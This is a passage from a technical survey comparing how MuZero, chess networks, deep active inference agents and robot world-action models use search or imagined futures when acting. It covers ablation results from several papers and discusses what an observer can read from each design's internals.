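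This doesn't work if the search never tries B, because B's target is then 0 and training would lower its prior further. To reduce this risk, the agents add random noise to the prior at the root while generating training games.

### A model trained only to predict reward, value and policy

AlphaZero uses the true rules of the game to find the state that each action leads to, so every node in its tree is a real board position. MuZero doesn't receive the rules for use in its tree. It learns a world model with three parts:

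- The representation function encodes the observations so far as a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next latent state for an action: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function gives a policy prior and a value for a latent state: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The superscript k counts imagined steps. To train the model, MuZero takes a recorded sequence, encodes its first state and runs the dynamics function forward for five steps using the recorded actions. It then minimizes the sum, over all steps, of three losses:

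L = Σₖ [ℓ_reward(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓ_value(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓ_policy(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)]

together with a small penalty on large weights. In this formula, u is the reward the agent received and π is the policy target from the search at that step. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the next 10 rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them, with the usual discounting.

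Unlike Dreamer, MuZero isn't trained to reconstruct the image from its latent states. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". They aim for value equivalence, meaning that a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. A value-equivalent model of the corridor with two exits would have to predict a reward of 4 after three steps left and 2 after three steps right, but its latent states wouldn't need to represent walls, doors or positions.

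MuZero's search can also simulate sequences that break the rules of the game. It excludes illegal moves only at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves low probabilities, and a simulation can continue past the end of the game. The tree still records which actions the search compared and how it valued them. An observer can therefore see that MuZero chose one action over another because of its value, but it is much harder to see what MuZero predicted would happen.

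### Results in Go and Atari, 2017 to 2019

The largest measured gain comes from Go. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network playing without search had 3,055. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If the scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Schrittwieser and colleagues later varied the amount of search in MuZero. In Go, a network trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds kept getting stronger as they extended the search to 10 seconds. It matched AlphaZero at these longer times even though AlphaZero searched with a perfect model.

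In Atari games, MuZero's average score rose only slightly with more simulations and stopped rising at around 100. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means choosing actions with the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that by the end of training, the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". In Ms. Pacman, search still improved on the network throughout training, but by much less than in Go.

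Search made a bigger difference to learning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which involves no search, the agent learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and reached a much lower final score. MuZero still learned an effective policy with even six simulations per move, too few to try all eight actions.

### Separating the uses of search

These tests don't show whether search helps mainly by giving the network better targets, by leading the agent into more useful situations during training, or by choosing better actions after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes.

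They ran ten copies of each version on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three simulated control tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero agent gets 100%. Versions that did not use search for their targets looked one step ahead instead.

| Full search for training targets | Search for acting during training | Search for acting at test time | Median score |
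|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training accounts for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between the weakest version and the full agent, and search at test time adds the other 9.7. The version that searches only during training, which scores 90.3%, resembles Dreamer in that it plans during training and then acts from its network. In a separate comparison that left out Go, Hamrick and colleagues switched off search in fully trained MuZero agents, and performance fell by 7.4 points.

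Go and Acrobot, a control task in which the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum, were exceptions to the median and the only environments that benefited strongly from search at test time. Sokoban did not, although people usually think of it as a planning problem. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may require less reasoning than they appear to. Consistent with this, searching only two steps deep during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go.

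More search at test time sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points below their normal level, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped, but usually by only about 2 points.

Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search that ignored the prior and chose the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. With five simulations in Sokoban, enough to try each of the five actions once, the agent did much worse than with its policy network alone. The simulator made no errors, so the problem was the value estimates. The network had learned values mostly for states that its usual actions led to, and some of its estimates for other states were badly wrong, so a search that tries every action is likely to find one that the network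 overrates.

In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues added a loss that trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same, so MuZero doesn't need unreadable latent states to benefit from search in the way it does.

### Why another study found larger gains

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, reported a much bigger advantage for search. They trained MuZero on two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the agent did substantially better with search than with its policy network alone.

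The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this, though neither tested whether they do. The first difference is when they measured performance. Hamrick et al. took their main scores from the last tenth of training, after the network had time to learn from the searches, whereas He et al. compared search with the policy network alone at many points during training. When a network is still learning, search can find good actions that the network does not yet prefer. He et al. suggest that search added little in the earlier study because the networks may already have reached the best possible policy.

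How the agents turned probabilities into actions probably matters too. In the main comparison by He and colleagues, both the network and the full agent sampled their actions, but only the full agent applied a temperature, which was 0.35 for Lunar Lander. If a search visits one action 35 times and another 15 times, a network that had learned these shares perfectly would take the second action 30% of the time, while the full agent at that temperature would take it only 8%. Some of the apparent gain from search may therefore come from choosing the most-visited action more often. Hamrick and colleagues applied the temperature before training the network, so their networks learned the sharper probabilities.

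The networks for the two control tasks were also very small. In Cart Pole, the latent state had 8 numbers and each layer had 16 units, which may have limited how much of the search's results the network could store.

He and colleagues mainly studied the learned model, comparing the rewards it predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. For sequences of one or two steps chosen by the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero, but they grew with length. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. A model from early in training was often inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policy the same agent learned later, so planning with that model would have had trouble finding that policy.

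To see how much this limits planning, He and colleagues replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions and the value network with random rollouts, so the search had to rely on the learned model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true model. When they restored the prior, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

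The prior steers the search toward familiar actions, whose outcomes the model predicts well, so the model looks more accurate than it is in general. This is useful for playing, but a person who wants to understand the agent may ask what it expected to happen if it had acted differently, and MuZero's model is least reliable for actions the agent would rarely take.

### Chess without search

More recently, several groups have trained networks to play chess without building a search tree. The best known is a transformer with 270 million parameters that Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They trained it on evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 on the website Lichess.

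The best version of this agent scores every legal move with a learned value function and plays the one with the highest value. It therefore does not act from a policy alone, though it looks only one move ahead.

The agent's rating also depends on its opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that it was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. They add that nobody has tested such networks in games with classical time limits, where players can think for much longer.

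The strongest network that chooses a move in a single pass comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed the network's architecture around the 64 squares of the board. The network is rated about 2374 without search, while Leela with search was rated 3444 in April 2026 and Stockfish was rated 3652. These ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the gaps between them don't measure the gain from search. The best programs still search, however, and better networks have so far improved search rather than replaced it. Adding the new architecture to the full program made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and led to tournament wins over Stockfish.

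Miłosz and colleagues tested the network without search on positions with a forced checkmate. It found the right moves in 99.9% of positions with a mate in one, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. They argue that the shortfall is partly due to how the network was trained. Its training targets were visit counts, which record how often a search explored each move, and the most explored move is not quite the same as the best move for a player that cannot search. The training games were also played with search, so the network playing alone reaches positions that were less common in its training data.

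To correct this, they trained the network further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, but its rating rose by only about 17 points. Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but made the network about 258 points weaker in actual games. Solving more puzzles evidently doesn't make up for the general strength that search provides.

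### How often search changes the network's choice

If search usually keeps the network's first choice, the network alone is a good guide to what the full agent will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) provides some evidence from an older Leela network, which chose correctly without search throughout the solution in 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles. A search that found every solution would therefore change the network's play in at most about one puzzle in nine.

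Sandmann and colleagues then looked at puzzles that the network got wrong even though one of its earlier layers favored the correct move. When they ran the search that Leela uses in training, the most visited move was correct in 99.4% of these puzzles. Search can therefore correct nearly all mistakes of this kind. The figure doesn't measure how often search overturns the network in ordinary games, because they selected the puzzles for the network's mistakes.

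In one of the puzzles, the winning move gives up a rook. The network assigned this move a probability of only 12%, compared with 40% for a safer rook move. But it estimated the chance of winning at 97.9% after the sacrifice and 0.8% after the safer move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the correct move than for the move it chose. The program could have avoided the mistake just by trying both moves and comparing the results. The policy output does not include that comparison, even though Sandmann and colleagues found signs that the network represents future moves internally.

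Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer network. When it failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, so a search guided by its prior would reach that move early. A poor prior still slows the search. With enough simulations, Leela solved the puzzles that its network had got wrong, but it needed fewer simulations when Sandmann and colleagues took the prior from the second-to-last layer, which ranked the correct move higher.

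## What does the habit network do in deep active inference?

Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed active inference as a theory of the brain. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing a single quantity, free energy. Deep active inference agents are artificial agents that follow this theory and use neural networks for the world model. Many also have a habit network, an amortized policy that proposes an action in one pass. In the best-known design, the habit network guides a tree search, much as the policy prior does in AlphaZero. In other designs, an amortized policy chooses actions with little or no planning.

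Deep active inference agents look unusually easy to interpret because they store their preferences explicitly, as a probability distribution over outcomes. A planner uses that distribution in every decision, but a habit network doesn't receive it as an input, so the preferences can affect the network's choices only through training.

### Free energy and expected free energy

An active inference agent can't observe the state s of its surroundings directly. It receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and has a world model that gives the probability P(s) of each state before the observation and the probability P(o | s) of the observation in each state. Its estimate of the state is a distribution Q(s), which it adjusts to minimize the variational free energy:

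F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

The first term keeps the estimate close to what the model predicted, and the second makes it account for the observation. F is lowest when Q(s) is the exact probability of each state given the observation. Dreamer's world model trains on a very similar sum, so the two approaches differ mainly in how they evaluate actions.

Active inference agents rate plans by their expected free energy. A plan u is a sequence of actions (the literature calls it a "policy", though it isn't a rule for every state). For one future step, the expected free energy is

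G(u) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o, u) ‖ Q(s | u)]]

C(o) is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to outcomes the agent should seek, so the first term is low for plans that lead to them. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the observation is expected to change the agent's estimate of the state. Agents add up G over the steps of a plan and select plans with probability proportional to exp(−γG(u)), where a higher γ makes the agent favor the best plan more strongly.

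Suppose a robot can recharge at one of two stations. Its preference distribution gives a full charge a probability of 0.6, a half charge 0.3 and no charge 0.1. Station A always provides a half charge. Station B provides a full charge if it works and nothing if it is broken, and the robot considers these equally likely. By going to B, the robot would learn whether the station works, gaining ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information.

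| Action | −E[ln C(o)] | Information gain | G | Probability with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.38 |
| Go to B | 1.407 | 0.693 | 0.714 | 0.62 |

The robot is more likely to go to B because it would learn something there, even though A has the better expected outcome. A person who read only the robot's preferences would expect it to choose A. An observer who sees both the preference term and the information term can tell whether the robot is making a visit for information or for the charge.

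Both the strength and the order of the preferences matter. If the first term counted four times as much, A would become the better choice. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) point out in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that the scale of the preferences therefore plays the same role as the weight on an exploration bonus in reinforcement learning.

Designers often derive the preferences from a reward function. *Generalised free energy and active inference* describes reward as "the log probability of a given observation", and Nuijten and de Vries make the preferences C(o) proportional to exp(r(o)). Reading the preferences of an agent built this way amounts to reading its reward function.

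### Habits as a prior over plans

In the discrete version of the theory, agents have a short list of states and plans, and a habit doesn't need a network. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, give each plan a prior probability E(u), which grows each time the agent selects that plan. Leaving out the evidence from recent observations, the probability of a plan becomes

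P(u) ∝ E(u) × exp(−γG(u))

If the robot has gone to station A nine times out of ten, its priors are 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability that it goes to A again rises from 0.38 to 0.85. The increase comes only from how often it has gone there, since its preferences and expected free energies are the same as before.

Friston and colleagues also give the agent a habit, an option that determines the next state from the current one, whatever the context. The agent learns this habit by observing its own behavior. They tested the agent in a simulated maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm and a cue in the lower arm that shows which arm has the reward. The agent has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm after entering it. Its log preferences are 3 for the reward, −3 for an empty arm and 0 for anything else, so it expects the reward about 20 times as strongly as a neutral outcome.

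In one simulation, the reward stayed on the same side for 64 trials, and the agent formed a habit of visiting the cue and then collecting the reward. At trial 48, Friston and colleagues changed the agent's preferences so that it preferred the neutral outcome. The agent continued its habit, which grew stronger with each repetition. When they made the change after only 16 trials, before the habit had fully formed, the agent changed its behavior at once, without having to sample the reward it no longer preferred. An observer who knew the new preferences would have correctly predicted only the second agent's behavior.

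Some agents use habits to save computation. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, an agent stores the values of its plans from earlier trials. It can then choose the plan with the highest stored value under its current beliefs, without evaluating the plans again.

### A habit network that guides a search

Larger problems have too many plans to list. *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) combines a Monte Carlo tree search with a habit network, Q(a | s), that learns from the search. The agent's world model consists of an encoder, a decoder and a transition network, which predicts the next state.

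The search favors actions with a high score. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, write the score as

score(s, a) = −G(s, a) + c × Q(a | s) / (1 + N(s, a))

G(s, a) is the average expected free energy the search has found through action a, N(s, a) is the number of visits, and c is 1. The formula resembles AlphaZero's but lacks the factor √N(s), so the bonus for a neglected action does not grow as the search goes on. In states new to the tree, the search samples actions directly from the habit network.

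After the search, the agent samples its action from P(a), the share of visits each action received. The habit network then learns to reproduce that action from the state where the agent took it. Its loss is the divergence D = KL[Q(a | s) ‖ P(a)].

The search ends early if one action's share of the visits exceeds an equal share by more than a set threshold. With three actions and a threshold of 0.1, this happens once an action has more than 43% of the visits. A strong habit can shorten the search by concentrating the visits on one action, but the agent still chooses its action based on the visits.

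Fountas and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks, encoding the rewards of both as preferences over observations. In object sorting, the agent moves a square, ellipse or heart across the bottom edge of an image, and the reward depends on the shape and where it crosses. In a task from Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena, the agent has to reach green objects and avoid red ones.

In object sorting, agents with information terms collected about as much reward as one that only maximized reward, but they explored more and became better at predicting the reward. Fountas and colleagues accept that if the goal is only to maximize reward, the full expected free energy may offer no advantage.

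The agent performed best at object sorting with a threshold of about 0.8. It has four actions in this task, so the largest possible lead over an equal share is 0.75. This is below the threshold, so the search must have always run to its limit. In Animal-AI, the best settings were a threshold of about 0.1 and a limit of only 16 simulations.

Fountas and colleagues also let the habit network act alone in object sorting. Producing the learning curves took about 10 hours per agent with the habit network and about four days with the full search. They plot the habit network's performance but don't give numbers for it, so it is hard to compare this agent's dependence on search with MuZero's.

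### The divergence between habit and plan

The divergence D also adjusts how precisely the agent predicts its next state. The transition network's prediction is a Gaussian distribution, and the agent divides its variance by a precision ω. With the settings for Animal-AI,

ω = 2 / (1 + exp((D − 0.5) / 0.1)) + 5

Suppose the search gives "forward" a probability of 0.8 and each turn 0.1. If the habit network gives the same probabilities, D is 0 and ω is 7.0. If the network is untrained and gives each action a probability of one third, D is 0.51 and ω falls to 5.9. The agent is meant to learn transitions in more detail where it has already formed a habit, because a large divergence indicates that it still knows little about the situation. *Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines* (2024) likewise treats the divergence as a kind of uncertainty.

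D could also show an observer how far the amortized policy is from what planning would recommend in the same state. If D is small, the search would probably have led to the same action. But calculating D requires running the search, which an agent skips when it acts from habit to save time. The habit network also guides the search, so a short search may agree with a bad habit because it explored few alternatives.

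### Rebuilding the agent part by part

Champion and colleagues studied which parts of a deep active inference agent enable it to solve a task. They built an agent in four stages, none of which used a tree search, and trained each version for 500,000 iterations on their own implementation of object sorting. For comparison, a standard deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action without a world model, collected a total reward of about 50,000.

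| Networks | How the agent acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | At random | About −7,000 |
| The same, with a transition network | At random | About −7,000, but good predictions |
| The same, with a critic | From the critic's estimate for each action | Solves the task only if the critic predicts reward alone |
| The same, with a policy network | From the policy network | Most versions crash, and none solves the task |

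Champion and colleagues tried five objectives for the critic, and the four that included an information term all failed. With the main version, the agent almost always chose "down". In theory, the second term of the expected free energy, G, is minus the expected information gain, so it can't be positive. Champion and colleagues estimated it with a divergence between the transition network's prediction and the encoder's estimate, which can't be negative. An agent that minimizes this divergence has a reason to stick to actions whose results it already predicts well, which is the opposite of exploring. Adding even 1% of this term to a reward-maximizing agent partway through training sharply reduced the reward the agent collected.

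With a policy network, 14 of the 15 versions failed numerically. The remaining version maximized reward and sampled its actions from the policy network, but it did no better than chance. Its policy network had learned representations similar to the critic's, so Champion and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the random sampling of actions rather than to what the network had learned.

Champion and colleagues confirm that the original agent of Fountas and colleagues solves object sorting, so these failures don't rule out the design. They could not, however, reproduce the agent's training in Animal-AI. They also found that the critic agent that solved the task had a worse world model than the agent that acted at random, probably because the critic agent was trained on less varied data. Judging these two agents by their predictions would therefore have made the random agent look more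 competent.

Nuijten and de Vries show that information gain can help when the agent estimates it differently. In their agent, the last layer of the world model has a probability distribution over its weights, which gives an exact formula for the information gain about those weights. The agent replans at every step by gradient descent through the world model and has no learned policy or critic.

After ten episodes of learning from scratch, the agent kept a pendulum upright 75% of the time. The next best method, a planner with an exploration bonus tuned for the task, kept it upright 27% of the time. Without the information terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three of four tasks. On the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart, it reached 89% with or without them, because even random actions often swing the pole upright.

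An observer can follow how this agent's reasons for acting change. After the first episode of the pendulum task, the information gain was typically 0.105 nats in states the agent had not visited and 0.038 in those it had, and the agent then explored the unvisited ones. By the tenth episode, it was acting almost entirely for the preferred outcome. The information terms contributed only about 0.03 nats per step, while the preference term began at 6.9 and fell to 0 as the pendulum came upright.

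### When the amortized policy does most of the work

Few deep active inference agents plan at every step. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) sorts them into those that select actions through explicit plans, those that use a policy mapping states to actions, and those that search with an amortized prior.

Beren Millidge, who distinguished direct from amortized optimization, presented an agent that uses amortized optimization in 2020. As Champion and colleagues describe it, a critic learns to predict the expected free energy of each action, and a policy network learns to match the probabilities that follow from the critic's estimates. The critic's target is the information term minus the current reward, plus its own estimate for the next step. The agent solves the task of balancing a pole on a cart. An observer can read the critic's estimate for each action, but this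 single learned number doesn't show how much comes from preferences and how much from information.

*Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) moves further toward Dreamer. Its actor chooses actions without consulting the world model, which is used to improve the actor. The transition network takes a representation of the actor's weights as input and predicts, in one pass, the state many steps ahead if the actor stays in control. The agent calculates the expected free energy of that prediction and adjusts the actor's weights to reduce it. The paper tests the agent in a simulated industrial system where actions have delayed effects. An observer can decode the predicted state to see the predicted outcome for this actor, but not the steps in between.

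Other agents combine the two kinds of control. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues describe an earlier design that adds the outputs of a network and a planner:

P(a) = γQ(a) + (1 − γ) × softmax(−G)

Here γ is the network's share of the decision. The network learns long-term value without using the world model, while the planner evaluates only the near future. Expected free energy can explain only the planner's share.

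Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) use the amortized policy as a starting point for planning in *Control as Hybrid Inference*. The agent runs the policy forward in its world model to get a first distribution over action sequences, and a planner then refines that distribution by simulating and scoring alternatives. They first tried this on a simple task in which a point has to pass through a hole in a wall. Early in training, the policy was very uncertain and the planner determined the result. By the end, planning barely changed what the policy proposed.

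On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the combined agent learned faster and performed better than either the policy or the planner alone. The planner alone did worse than in earlier work, which Tschantz and colleagues attribute to their smaller networks, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of combining the policy and planner.

This agent still simulates and scores its actions after the policy has taken over, so an observer can check whether planning supports them. Tschantz and colleagues suggest saving computation by ending the planning phase once the policy is certain enough, as measured by the standard deviation of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) similarly proposes planning only where necessary. But a policy can be certain and out of date, because the same weights produce both its actions and their standard deviation.

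Recent work on robots still uses expected free energy (G) to choose between plans but evaluates fewer of them. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) uses a diffusion policy, which generates action sequences from random noise, and weights a prior over plans by exp(−G), as in the discrete theory of habits. A plan that the prior rules out can't be chosen, however low its expected free energy. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) adds an abstract world model that predicts only the slowly changing part of the state, because rating every possible action sequence would be intractable on a real robot.

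### What an observer can read when the habit acts

Suppose the charging robot goes to station A from habit alone. An observer can still read its preference distribution and its estimate of the state, including its belief that B has an even chance of working. But the robot has not computed an expected free energy for either station, so it has no record of what it expected to gain by going to A. As with Dreamer, the observer can calculate the values afterwards, getting 1.204 for A and 0.714 for B. The lower value for B shows that it was the better choice by the robot's own preferences, but doesn't explain why the robot went to A.

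Even if the values had favored A, they would not necessarily be the robot's reason for choosing it, because they would be the same if the habit had formed under different preferences that also favored A.

How much the state estimate explains about an action depends on the policy's input. The habit network of Fountas and colleagues takes the latent state as input, as Dreamer's actor does, so a mistaken estimate can explain a mistaken action. The actor of Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues takes the observation instead. Decoding that agent's latent state shows how its world model represents the situation, but the actor may extract different information from the same image.

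An observer also cannot settle the matter by inferring preferences from behavior. Friston and colleagues note that any behavior is approximately optimal under some set of prior preferences. In their maze, the agent with the established habit had stored preferences that now favored the neutral outcome, but it behaved just like an agent that still preferred the reward.

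## Do recent robot and language agents use their world models when they act?

Many recent robot policies start from a video generator, a network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes tend to change. Some of these robots generate a picture of the future before they move. Others learn to predict video during training but skip the prediction at run time, which usually reduces their performance only a little on familiar tasks but often reduces it a lot on unfamiliar ones. Even the robots that generate a future usually don't compare the outcomes of different actions. Language agents can be given a world model as a tool, but in the main study of this, most agents did no better with it.

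### World-action models

*From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial by Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), defines a world-action model as a policy that couples choosing actions with predicting future observations. The more common vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction straight to actions.

The two main designs differ in what they do at run time. Here o is the current image, l is the instruction, v is the future frames, and a is the next short sequence of actions, called an action chunk.

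Imagine first: sample v from p(v | o, l), then sample a from p(a | o, l, v).

Skip the imagining: sample a from p(a | o, l).

In the first design, the video part uses only the image and the instruction to predict what will probably happen next, including what the robot will do. It doesn't take a candidate action as input, so strictly speaking it isn't a world model.

Generating a video is slow because the model starts from random noise and removes it over many passes through billions of weights. Zhang and colleagues also describe faster designs that use the video network's internal features without finishing the video, but these features are "harder to inspect" than a generated video.

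### Fast-WAM: training on video without imagining it

A world-action model might perform well because it predicts the future when it acts, or because learning to predict video helped it represent the current scene better. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the robot policy in *Fast-WAM* to separate these two explanations. It combines a video generator with 5 billion parameters and an action network with 1 billion, and it produces 32 actions at a time.

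Fast-WAM learns to generate both future frames and actions by removing noise from recorded examples. If y is a recorded action chunk or a set of future frames, ε is random noise and t is a number between 0 and 1, the network f receives the mixture

yₜ = (1 − t)y + tε

and minimizes the squared error ‖f(yₜ, t, o, l) − (ε − y)‖². The total loss adds the error on actions to a weighted error on video.

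Both parts of the network are transformers, in which attention lets each part of the input draw information from the others. A mask blocks some of these connections:

| | From the current image | From future frames | From actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current image can draw information | Yes | No | No |
| Future frames can draw information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actions can draw information | Yes | No | Yes |

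Fast-WAM can leave out the future frames at run time because its actions don't depend on them, directly or indirectly. Video training still affects the actions because it changes the weights that process the current image.

Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants on two sets of simulated tasks: RoboTwin, which has more than 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO, which has 40 manipulation tasks.

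| Version | Imagines at run time? | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates frames and actions together | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates frames first, then actions | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping the imagining cost nothing on RoboTwin and at most 0.9 points on LIBERO. Skipping the video training cost 8.0 and 4.1 points.

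Fast-WAM and the frames-first version are about equally good overall, but their success rates differ widely on some tasks, so they evidently learned to act differently. In RoboTwin's randomized scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 97% of trials and the frames-first version in 57%. In moving a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM succeeded in 64% of trials and the frames-first version in 85%.

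Yuan and colleagues also trained the policies on 60 hours of demonstrations of a real robot folding towels. Without video training, the robot succeeded only 10% of the time. Among the versions with video training, the frames-first version succeeded most often, while Fast-WAM finished faster. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 810 for the frames-first version.

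Like Dreamer, Fast-WAM uses prediction to shape its policy during training but not to choose actions. But Dreamer's actor learns from the rewards its world model predicts, whereas Fast-WAM's action network learns to copy demonstrations. Fast-WAM's training doesn't use its video predictions to judge whether one action is better than another.

### What happens in unfamiliar conditions

These tests stayed close to the training data. Even RoboTwin's randomized scenes were familiar, since 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations came from such scenes. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the same architecture in harder conditions. The two versions it compared differed only in whether the attention mask let actions attend to future frames.

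| Test | With future frames | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task (normally 40 to 50) | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Tasks left out of training | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| The same, after training on video of those tasks | 69.90% | 5.90% |

In the last row, the robot had seen video of the new tasks but no record of the actions that produced it, so only the video part of the model could learn from it. If the robot can use the video part's predictions when choosing actions, it only has to work out how to bring about the predicted future. Without those predictions, it learned almost nothing from the video about what to do.

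*iWAM*, by Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), reports an even larger gap. They trained policies on DROID, a varied collection of 95,000 recorded robot movements from 564 scenes, and tested them in places the robot had never seen. On three simulated tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2% of the time and a frames-first policy 96.7%. On three tasks with a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after failing to grasp it.

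Wang, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *GlanceWAM* that imagining future frames is slow mainly because robots do it too often and look too short a time ahead. The scene barely changes during a single 0.8-second action chunk, so their policy imagines one frame about 3 seconds ahead and uses it for roughly four chunks while generating the next frame in the background. It produces the actions for a chunk in 48 milliseconds. In simulated kitchens with layouts and objects absent from the training data, GlanceWAM succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a similar policy that had video training but no imagined frame.

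Wang and colleagues then tested whether the policy uses the frame. In a slightly simpler version of GlanceWAM, blanking out the frame lowered success from 71.5% to 61.6%, below the rate of the policy that never had one. Overwriting small patches of the frame changed the actions most where it showed the gripper touching something, such as the edge of a cabinet door.

The studies that compared Fast-WAM with closely matched policies that predict video at run time all found little difference on familiar simulated tasks. Yuan and colleagues concluded that predicting video helps mainly during training, but Zhou and colleagues say it is required at run time. Unfamiliar conditions explain much of this disagreement, since the same two models can score 0.9 points apart in one test and 64 points apart in another.

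Imagining also helped on familiar tasks in the test with 10 demonstrations, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the benefit, and a shortage of data matters too. Wang and colleagues also found a large gap on familiar tasks. After training on 50 demonstrations of each of five real-robot tasks, GlanceWAM succeeded 79.2% of the time and Fast-WAM 48.0%. The two policies use different video generators, though, so imagining may not account for the whole difference. The training procedure also matters. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks, Kapoor and colleagues measured a 7.1-point advantage for the frames-first policy when the video and action parts trained together, but only a 3.1-point advantage when the video part trained first.

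A policy can also cope with change without imagining. The vision-language-action model π0.5 doesn't generate video at run time, but it was trained on a lot of robot data. It succeeded 65.0% of the time on Kapoor and colleagues' simulated tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' test with changed cameras and lighting, it reached 84.4%, well above the policy that imagined. However, it reached only 9.4% on tasks left out of training.

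### How much of the future the robot needs

The robot may not need a finished prediction of future frames. Zhou and colleagues took the version that used future frames, which normally removes noise in ten passes, and stopped the video part after the first pass, whose input for the future frames is pure noise. In four tests on one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the version without future frames by 8 to 90 points, and the remaining nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

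Simple-WAM, a policy based on this finding, takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the version that finishes its frames and 62 for the version with no frames. It succeeded in 79.5% of trials under changed conditions, more than either of the other two.

This is fast, but it makes it hard to see what the robot expects. When t = 1, the network's input is ε, which contains no information about the actual future y. The best it can do is predict ε − E[y | o, l], where the second term is the average of all the futures that might follow. Decoding the result would show a blur. The network's internal features may contain more than this average, but nobody can view them as a picture.

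Kapoor and colleagues found that a policy trained with a single pass over random noise did as well as a frames-first policy on LIBERO-PRO but succeeded less than 3% of the time on DROID. They attribute the failure to a mismatch in training. For example, the random noise may correspond to a future in which the robot reaches for a cup from the left, while the demonstration shows it reaching from the right. In LIBERO, the possible futures are so alike that this hardly matters, but in DROID they vary far more.

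Their own policy, iWAM, avoids the mismatch as follows:

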